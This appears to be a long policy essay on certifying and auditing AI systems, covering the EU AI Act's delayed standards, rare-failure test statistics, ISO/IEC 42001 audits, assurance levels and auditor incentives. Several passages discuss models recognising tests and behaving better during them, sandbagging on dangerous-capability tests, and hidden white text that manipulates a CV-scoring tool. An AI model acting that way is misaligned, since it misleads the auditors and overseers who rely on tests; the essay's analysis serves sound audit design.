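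A company audited against its own framework sets the standard it has to meet. Kalkar and colleagues complain that AI companies "set their own rules and grade their own homework", and an outside auditor would take over only the grading. This arrangement also rewards vague commitments. If one developer promises "appropriate safeguards" and another promises that its model will refuse 99.9% of a fixed set of requests for help with weapons, the second fails if its model refuses only 99.8%, while the first can hardly fail. A company can also rewrite its framework when a new model is about to cross a threshold.

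Developers are often the first to see a new danger, and they can revise a framework in weeks, whereas a standards committee takes years. An audit against a framework is therefore useful, as long as the auditor can also report that the framework itself is weak. A certificate cannot include that criticism. If anyone does certify that a company follows its framework, the certificate should state the framework's version and who wrote it.

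### Europe's missing standards

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A company that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission requests the standards, and experts on a joint committee, JTC 21, write them. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee in June 2021.

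The standards are far behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. JTC 21 missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

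One standard is now in force, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for providers of AI. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the necessary decision (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The standard covers how a company organises its work, controls its systems over their life cycle and documents what it does, so for now it changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims in announcing that it "changes everything". In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements about a product's design and properties to requirements about the company that makes it. EN 18286 has to be an exception because the article of the Act that it supports is about quality management.

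The other standards were still in development in October 2026. A certifier can compare the CV company's management with a harmonised standard, but there is none for the tool's accuracy, logs or cybersecurity. The Commission hasn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the same legal presumption.

In a 2026 amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems and gave the delayed standards as one reason. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

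The CV company has sixteen more months to comply, so there is now a reasonable chance that the standards will be ready before its deadline. But it could also spend those months building to drafts that the committee later revises. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes to the Act more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gave itself more time. Her main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and finished standards would clarify those demands without reducing them.

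### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

Some of the most important requirements concern failures that should almost never happen. A standard might require that the CV tool give an applicant someone else's score in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A laboratory that runs 1,000 trials and sees no mix-ups has learned little about whether the tool meets that requirement.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 1,000 clean trials show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

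That test is hard on good systems too. A tool that fails once in 20,000 cases is twice as good as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need to fail only about once in 585,000 cases. A standard can be more forgiving and allow a failure or two, but then it needs more trials to give the same confidence:

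| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a tool failing 1 in 20,000 times passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% |

The standard has to set the number of allowed failures in advance. If a laboratory plans for 30,000 clean trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400 trials, it gives the tool a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of approving a bad tool above 5%.

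How long marking takes depends on who or what does it. Software can compare 30,000 scores with 30,000 names overnight. If a doctor spends five minutes on each answer from a medical chatbot, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours. Markers also miss failures. If they notice only half of them, finding none in 30,000 answers shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. A laboratory could produce 30,000 CVs by filling 300 templates with different names and dates. But if the fault depends on the layout of the CV, the laboratory has run closer to 300 trials, and the upper bound is about 1%.

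The calculation fails when users are adversarial, because they don't pick their inputs at random. Suppose an applicant discovers that the tool gives full marks to any CV containing a certain line of white text on a white background, which a human reader can't see. That line might never appear in a test on 30,000 ordinary CVs, so the tool passes. Then the applicant posts the trick online, and within a week thousands of people are using it. The tool hasn't changed since the test, but its failure rate has risen from practically zero to the share of applicants who use the trick. A model that could recognise a test and behave better during it would cause a similar problem, since its clean trials would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

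Inputs also change without anyone meaning harm. A university might redesign its degree certificates, or applicants might start writing their CVs with a new chatbot, and the tool then receives documents unlike those in the test. The bound of 3/n still holds for the old mix of CVs, but it may not hold for the mix that applicants send now.

For deliberate attacks, a standard can specify how testers must search for failures instead of setting a maximum failure rate. It could require five skilled testers to spend two weeks trying to manipulate the tool, with a set level of access to its workings. Passing then means that five skilled testers with that much time and access didn't find a way to manipulate it. This is a weaker claim than a failure rate of "fewer than 1 in 10,000", but the evidence supports it.

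### Waiting for better standards, or starting with part of the system

Researchers have proposed many ways to audit AI, but they seldom connect them to a standard. In their August 2026 review of 58 documents on system integration audits, which examine more than the model itself, Davis and colleagues found that fewer than 5% (at most two documents) referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, with an average of seven qualities per document.

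Davis and colleagues compared this literature with aviation, where auditors are independent, follow a standard and test whole systems for system-level faults. Most of the AI audits lacked independent auditors and a standard to follow. One team said it had audited systems for spotting skin cancer but measured only how well the models performed. Only 10.3% of the documents assessed whether the parts of a system are compatible, and 6.9% assessed whether it is clear who has the authority to overrule the system.

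The 5% figure describes research more than commercial practice. Almost two thirds of the documents proposed or conceptualised an audit instead of applying an existing method. Davis and colleagues also searched mainly academic databases and did not include ISO and IEEE standards themselves among the documents they reviewed. A survey of firms that sell audits today would probably find many more references to ISO/IEC 42001, but it might not find many more agreed tests for whole systems.

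This is a good reason to wait before certifying whole AI systems as "safe" or "trustworthy", but a weaker reason to delay all certification. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating the criteria examiners can already verify from those they can't yet measure reliably. A standards body would set minimum requirements, and further obligations would phase in as the methods improve. Examiners would have to say when they have no reliable method for answering a question.

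Starting early risks producing standards that cover mostly what is easy to measure. Evaluation could become a lucrative business, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that it will be reduced to streamlined checklists with little scientific rigour. Companies that have paid to meet an early standard will also resist a harder one. A standard for the CV tool that covered only logging and the name test might stay that way for years because every company selling such a tool had already passed.

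But waiting also has drawbacks. The EU postponed its law's obligations because the standards the law depended on didn't exist, and hiring tools went on scoring people in the meantime. Committees also learn from seeing a standard used. Laboratories that run the name test on fifty real tools will find out which instructions they interpret differently, which is hard to discover from a draft.

On balance, it makes sense to certify individual properties as soon as their tests work, and to leave the rest to audit reports. The CV tool could get a certificate for its logs and its name-test ratio, while the auditors reported on manipulation and two-column CVs without giving a verdict. Likewise, a certifier could confirm that a frontier developer restricts who can copy its model, while an audit report covered whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The certificate should list the important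 questions it doesn't cover on the same page as the ones it does. A criterion would move from the report to the certificate once separate laboratories get matching results and those results predict what happens in use.

### Who should write the standards

The people who know most about an AI system usually work for the company that sells it. They can help a standards committee avoid writing tests that nobody can run, but if they make up most of the committee, they may write requirements that their employers already meet, or expensive ones that keep smaller rivals out of the market.

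Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the standards committee JTC 21. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) had told the group that industry still made up the majority of participants, and that this made sense for highly technical standards. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

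Both statements could be true if the membership changed, or if some of the independents are consultants with corporate clients. Outsiders can't easily check either explanation. The committee's online list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Both the list and the questionnaire results are behind a login. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about each other's affiliations without consent.

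Headcounts probably matter less than how much time participants can give. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford. The EU tries to compensate with grants. The consumer organisation ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year, the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. These grants cover their work on all European standards, from toys to lifts, of which AI is only a part.

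The money seems to buy some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ECOS, however, appears to follow the AI work without taking an active part.

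Others also check the committee's work. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then vote on it. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work as observers without a vote. The Commission reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect, and member states or the European Parliament can object afterwards. This final review is limited because the Commission can reject a poor standard but can't rewrite its technical content, and when the standards are already late, a rejection delays them further. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the standards proved inadequate. If the committee expects the Commission to take over when a standard is weak, it has a good reason to write a better one.

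The Commission refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude companies that make AI systems and the committee would lose their expertise. That is a fair objection to excluding people, but it doesn't apply to requiring them to disclose their interests. An engineer can name her employer, and a consultant his clients, and still help to write a test. The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

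It would also help to divide the work of writing a standard among different groups. Choosing between a ratio of 0.80 and one of 0.95 means deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate, the kind of objective the Schwartz Reisman working group wanted governments to set. Engineers, including those from industry, are better placed to work out how many CVs the test needs. Kalkar and colleagues would have separate institutions, such as academic laboratories and national measurement institutes, validate the test methods. Certifiers should contribute what they learn from using a standard, but they shouldn't control the drafting, because they earn more from a standard that is quick to check and easy to sell.

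## How the examination is done and how long its result holds

Auditors can usually check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, in under a month. Sigman (2025), an employee of the US certifier Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that the first stage takes one or two days and the second takes one to three weeks. The certificate then lasts three years, during which a company that releases a new version of its model every six weeks will release 26 versions.

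### From application to decision

Certifiers of AI management systems follow two standards, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for all management systems and ISO/IEC 42006 for those covering AI. NABCB, an Indian accreditor, inspects certifiers using a checklist that reproduces the clauses of both, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

Suppose the invented CV company wants this certificate for its management, alongside the product certificate for its tool. In its application, the company describes what the certificate should cover, lists its sites and any outsourced work, and names any consultant who helped set up the management system. The certifier checks that it has people who understand this kind of AI and that nothing threatens its impartiality, then accepts or declines the application.

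Because the company proposes the scope, it could try to leave out the awkward parts. The certifier has to make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It also has to ask in advance whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material, the audit can't start until the company grants access.

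In the first stage, the auditors mostly read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to judge whether the company is ready for the second stage. They might notice that the policy requires a bias test before every release but that no document names the person who runs it. The company can fix this before the second stage, which the certifier can postpone if the gaps are serious.

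In the second stage, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and go through records. The rulebook lists only these three methods, so it doesn't require anyone to test a model, though certifiers may add other methods. The company knows the dates and the auditors' names beforehand, can object to an auditor for good reason, and normally provides a guide to accompany each auditor.

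Auditors read only a sample of the company's records. If the company changed its tool 200 times last year and skipped the bias test for ten of those changes, auditors who pick 20 change records at random have a 34% chance of seeing none of the ten. With 60 records, the chance falls below 3%. The auditors have to warn the company, at the closing meeting and in their report, that they worked from a sample, but buyers who see only the certificate may never get that warning.

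When auditors find that the company has broken a requirement, they record a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence. They must not suggest the cause or the solution, so the company works out what went wrong and proposes a correction. For a major nonconformity, which casts doubt on whether the management system works, the certifier has to verify the correction before granting a certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of the second stage, the auditors have to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan, so a newly certified company may still have known faults to fix.

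The person who decides on the certificate must not have taken part in the audit. This sensibly protects against auditors who become reluctant to fail friendly staff after spending three weeks with them. But the decision-maker works mainly from the auditors' file and can't spot a problem in records the auditors never opened.

After the certification decision, the auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, the first time within 12 months. Sigman describes these audits as shortened reviews of how the system is operating that cover a sample of the controls. A full recertification audit follows before the three years run out. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, received its certificate in November 2024 and announced a year later that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer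 to earn ISO 42001* that IBM completed its first certification in under three months with no nonconformities. Clean results like these could come from excellent management or from an undemanding audit, and an outsider can't tell which without the audit report.

### Reading Snowflake's certificate

Snowflake is a US company that stores and analyses other companies' data and develops AI services for them. Schellman's two-page *Certificate of Registration* (2025) confirms that Snowflake's AI management system meets the standard.

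The next paragraph limits the scope to the management system supporting the Snowflake AI Data Cloud Services, in Snowflake's roles as an AI developer and a provider of AI products and services. It refers to a statement of applicability dated 29 January 2025, which isn't attached. Readers would need that statement to know which of the standard's 38 controls Snowflake left out. The second page lists one location, an office in Menlo Park, California.

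The audit ended on 21 April 2025, and Schellman dated both its report and its decision 23 April. That looks quick for an independent review, although the reviewer may have seen drafts earlier. The certificate expires on 22 April 2028, subject to yearly surveillance audits, the first due by 23 April 2026. Anyone who opens the same PDF after that date can't tell whether the surveillance audit took place, and would have to ask Schellman or check the CertSearch database.

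In the conditions at the bottom, Schellman warns readers not to treat the certification as a guarantee against security breaches. It provides the information "AS IS", with no warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose. The conditions also include the compulsory statement about the labelling of products.

Neither page names a model or gives an error rate or test result. Whether any particular model is safe was outside Schellman's task.

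Other certificates are easier to misread. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, describes a scope that includes all of the company's AI-based automation products and the outside language models they use. But the small print says the certificate "shall in no way imply" that any of the company's products, processes or services are certified. A buyer who read only the list of products could wrongly conclude that they are.

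Companies add to the confusion. Gauthier and Leist explain that IBM's certificate is for the management system behind its Granite language models, but they also quote an IBM vice-president who is honoured to earn certification "for our flagship Granite models". TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then described the Granite 4.0 models themselves as certified, and attributed the certification to ISO, although Schellman had issued the certificate.

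Scopes also differ between companies that advertise the same standard. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and says that customers who want certification for their own use of Copilot must hire an assessor to examine their own controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, and notes that the standard doesn't mandate specific AI controls. Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its AI management system, also from Schellman. Its support site lists the certificate on a page about commercial products and refers users of consumer products to a different page. The certificate may therefore not cover free Claude accounts, and people who use them would need to check its scope.

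CEPA, a think tank, observes that these certificates don't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. It still thinks they are valuable to nervous corporate customers, because an outsider has examined how the company manages AI. That's fair if the customer is asking about the company's management.

### What examiners need to see

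Auditors need much more access to answer questions about the model itself. Brundage and colleagues propose that the depth of access depend on the risk and on how sure the auditors need to be.

At a minimum, examiners need to query the model through an API, with generous limits on the number of queries. They also need versions with the safeguards turned off, because tests on the finished product only show whether its filters catch the dangerous requests the examiners thought of. Testing without the filters shows how much help the model could give someone who got around them.

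Internal records help examiners check what a company says about itself. For example, a company may have a written release policy, but the log of a particular release can show that a manager approved it two days before the safety tests finished. Interviews are useful when nobody wrote anything down, or when the written account seems too neat to be accurate. Brundage and colleagues want thorough audits to include interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams.

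Auditors can easily miss internal deployments because customers never see them. A frontier developer may have research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when auditors correctly find that the flagship product is under control but overlook something riskier elsewhere in the company. Records of computing power can help auditors find what they have missed. If the models a company has disclosed account for only 70% of the computing it used last year, the auditors should ask about the other 30%.

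The examiners also need to confirm that they tested what customers get. The same model can behave quite differently after someone changes its instructions, connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter, so examiners may learn little about the product by testing a carefully prepared copy.

Developers have good reason to worry about this much access, since an auditor's laptop with a copy of a frontier model on it would be a valuable target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on locked-down devices, and that only part of the team sees the most sensitive material. Auditors should also keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a system that protects both sides' material during an evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security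 Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The less strict rules for ISO/IEC 42001 let the certifier decide whether it can do without the withheld material, and a certifier that wants to keep the client may be tempted to decide that it can.

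### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Access grows with each level, and the auditors take less on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
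| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; incident records; staff in several teams | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
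| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and hardware checks, with several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditors might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They largely take the company's word for what they didn't test. At AAL-2, they rerun some of the company's own tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure, which lets them catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. They still assume the company isn't trying to deceive them.

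AAL-3 removes most of that assumption and requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a well-resourced company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from the verification of arms control treaties, and think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they said AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year, if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They gave very tentative dates in 2027 for the top two levels.

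The levels are a proposal modelled on practice in other industries, and the costs are rough estimates. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI. But the scale makes it harder to present three weeks of queries as a thorough investigation of a company.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't fit neatly on the AAL scale. The auditors interview staff and check records against practice, as they would at AAL-2, but they don't have to test a model, which is the main activity at AAL-1. A company could therefore hold both the certificate and an AAL-1 report with little overlap between them.

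### Combining interviews with technical evidence

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a procedure for examining a system and the people behind it together. Six researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed the procedure, which has four parts. The first is a chart of who should be responsible for what at each stage, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. The second is a set of interview questions for everyone from company leaders to users and the people the system affects. Assessors then use a rubric to grade both the working practices and the results, such as the data and the model's performance, and a template to turn the grades into a report with recommendations.

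The researchers tried the procedure on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found that the procedure worked in both organisations and uncovered problems specific to each system. They also learned that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. An early assessment can find faults while they are still easy to fix, but the finished system may be quite different from the one assessed.

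This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who designed the procedure also ran both trials, and the experts judged how usable it seemed without applying it to a system of their own. The trials couldn't show whether a cheaper checklist would have found the same problems. The researchers call for larger studies that follow systems over a longer period.

A certifier couldn't adopt the procedure unchanged either, because the researchers want assessors to recommend concrete improvements, and the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 forbid certifiers to recommend specific solutions. The certifier would have to drop the recommendations or leave them to another firm. A company that mainly wants a better system would then lose the most useful part of the procedure.

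### When a model recognises the test

Anyone who relies on a test assumes that the system will behave in use as it did during the test. That is safe for a kettle, but it has become less safe for the most capable language models, some of which show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

A clean result can be much weaker evidence if models recognise the test, as a rough calculation shows. If one model in five would misbehave in real use, a test catches 95% of those models, and well-behaved models always pass, then a clean result lowers the chance that a model is bad from 20% to about 1%. If 60% of the bad models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 13%.

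Running more of the same tests hardly helps if the model detects every time that it is being tested. It will pass even 30,000 trials, and the usual calculation will give a very low failure rate that is little evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. Examiners would need other kinds of evidence, such as records of what the model did in real work.

A model that recognises a test may behave as it normally would or change its behaviour, and a clean result looks the same in both cases. A related problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to investigate this from AAL-2 upwards, using access to the model's internal workings. An AAL-1 audit would probably miss it.

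A certifier can truthfully state that a model refused 99.9% of a fixed set of dangerous requests in March. If the model showed signs of recognising the test, the certifier should say so next to the figure, because readers will otherwise assume that the model refuses just as often in real use.

### Three-year certificates and six-week models

Even a perfect examination shows only what a company was like when it was examined. If the company's management deteriorates at a random point in the year, the next yearly audit is six months away on average. If the auditors have only a 50% chance of noticing the problem at each audit, they will take 18 months on average to find it.

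The simplest remedy is an expiry date, which anyone can check. Making certificates for AI management systems expire every year, however, would conflict with existing rules. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates for management systems, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit and partly to prevent misuse of a three-year document. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejects this practice because the expiry date has to be consistent with the three-year recertification cycle, though the rulebook allows a scheme for a particular industry to specify a different cycle.

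A fixed validity period suits products poorly, though, because one year is too long for a model that changes every six weeks and needlessly short for one that never changes.

The EU's AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system complies with the Act. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the time of the original assessment don't count as substantial.

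This puts the effort where it's needed, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial. Usually the provider decides first, and it saves money by calling a change minor. Under the Act, providers of hiring tools also carry out the assessment themselves, so there is no outside certifier to object. The definition is also awkward to apply, because a company may have to repeat the test to find out whether a change has affected compliance. Small changes can add up too. Five updates that each lower the CV tool's ratio between groups by 0.005 would take it from 0.97 to 0.945, below the minimum of 0.95, although each looked minor.

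Under the rules for management certificates, the company's contract must also require it to tell the certifier without delay about anything that may affect the management system, such as a new owner, the departure of key technical staff or a major change to its processes.

Continuous monitoring depends less on the company's judgement. Brundage and colleagues would check faster-changing things more often. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review new models and serious incidents as they arise, and use software to monitor the live system for changes in behaviour and settings. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of them changed, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until it had reviewed the change.

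This would be easy for the CV tool, because software could run the name test on every new version overnight. It's much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody has agreed how large a change in its abilities should trigger a new examination. Software also detects only what someone has programmed it to measure.

When a check finds a problem, the certifier can suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid, or withdraw it. Suspension suits fast-changing systems because a certifier can impose it before knowing how serious the problem is, and lift it a week later if the system passes again. But if customers treat every suspension as a scandal, certifiers will hesitate to use it. Suspension also doesn't protect a buyer who doesn't hear about it, since the PDF on the company's website stays the same.

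A three-year term with a yearly audit seems reasonable for a management certificate, because a company's routines change fairly slowly. A product certificate for an AI system should end as soon as someone materially changes the system, and it should also have an expiry date in case nobody reports a change.

### A redesign and a retraining

The invented CV company holds a certificate for version 4.2 of its tool, which had a ratio of 0.97. In spring it redesigns the screen that shows employers the scores and moves the tool to faster servers. Customers will notice the difference, so the company calls the result version 5.0.

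The certifier compares version 5.0's model file with the one it examined and finds them identical. It then runs the 8,000 CVs from the original test through version 5.0, and every score matches the original. The ratio is therefore still 0.97, so the certifier can add version 5.0 to the certificate without a new examination.

In summer the company retrains the model on another year of hiring decisions. The screens look the same, so it calls the new version 5.1, even though retraining may have changed the score of every CV. The certificate doesn't apply to version 5.1, even if the new model is fairer, because all the evidence for the certificate came from a different model. The certifier tests version 5.1 on 4,000 new pairs of CVs. The model shortlists 1,200 of the CVs with white British-sounding names and 1,176 of those with South Asian-sounding names, a ratio of 0.98, and the certifier issues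 a new certificate.

Even if the tool hasn't been updated, a customer can use it in a way the certificate doesn't cover. The original test measured the ratio when the tool shortlisted about 30% of CVs. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and a South Asian-sounding name lowers a CV's score by the same small amount every time. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then get a ratio of about 0.947, slightly below the minimum, because the same difference in average scores lowers the ratio more when fewer CVs are shortlisted. The certificate should therefore state the range of cut-offs that the examiners tested.

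None of this affects the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as long as its staff followed the release procedure each time. If they had put version 5.1 on sale without the bias test that company policy requires, the auditors should record a nonconformity at the next surveillance audit, even though the tool was fairer than before.

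## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the client-pays model, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm again. If auditors discover that the CV company skipped a bias test, they have to report it to the company that hired them, which is the CV company itself. Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate pick their own certifier. Kalkar and colleagues point out that frontier developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators too.

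### What a lenient audit is worth

Suppose an audit firm earns $200,000 a year from an AI developer and finds a serious fault in the developer's safety testing. If the firm reports the fault plainly, it has a 40% chance of keeping the contract for another year. If it describes the fault as minor, the chance is 90%. The lenient report adds 50 percentage points, so it is worth 0.5 × $200,000 = $100,000 to the firm. (All these numbers are invented.)

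The firm must also weigh the risk of being caught. Suppose that would cost it $2 million in fines and lost business. If 2% of lenient reports come to light, the expected cost is $40,000 and leniency is still profitable. If 10% do, the expected cost rises to $200,000 and leniency is no longer profitable.

| Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Net gain from leniency if the client chooses the next auditor | Net gain if someone else chooses |
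|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $40,000 | +$60,000 | −$40,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | 0 | −$100,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | −$100,000 | −$200,000 |

A supervisor can make leniency unprofitable for auditors by catching it more often or raising the fines, but this gets harder as the client becomes more valuable. If leniency keeps a client for another five years, it is worth $500,000 in fees to the auditor, and the supervisor has to catch one lenient report in four to cancel that gain.

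If someone other than the client picks next year's auditor, and ignores how the client feels about this year's report, leniency doesn't improve an audit firm's chances of being rehired. The firm then has nothing to gain from leniency, so even a 2% risk of being caught is a reason to be honest.

The audit firm could still profit from doing less work. If its fee is guaranteed, skipping $50,000 worth of tests saves more than the $40,000 expected penalty. So someone also needs to re-check a share of the audits.

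Few auditors deliberately make this calculation, and many would refuse to soften a finding for any amount of money. But if developers tend to choose more lenient firms, those firms will grow and strict ones will lose clients, even if no auditor changes a finding.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

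Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Those in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do it. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited a firm to three years in a row at the same factory and each team to 15 factories a year, and they let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports.

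Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the experiment, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed one of these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit,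 and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported readings just below the limit for nearly three quarters of the factories, perhaps because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

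| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | 5% |
| Factories just below the particulate limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Factories just below the particulate limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more factories just below the particulate limit than the re-checks found.

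About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the factory was only slightly over.

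A few very polluting factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution roughly halved, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues report that the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

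### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each change mattered, because each factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few factories to test every change separately, and they also thought some would fail alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring auditors business, which would work against the re-checks. If nobody re-checked the readings, auditors could collect the higher fee and keep making up numbers.

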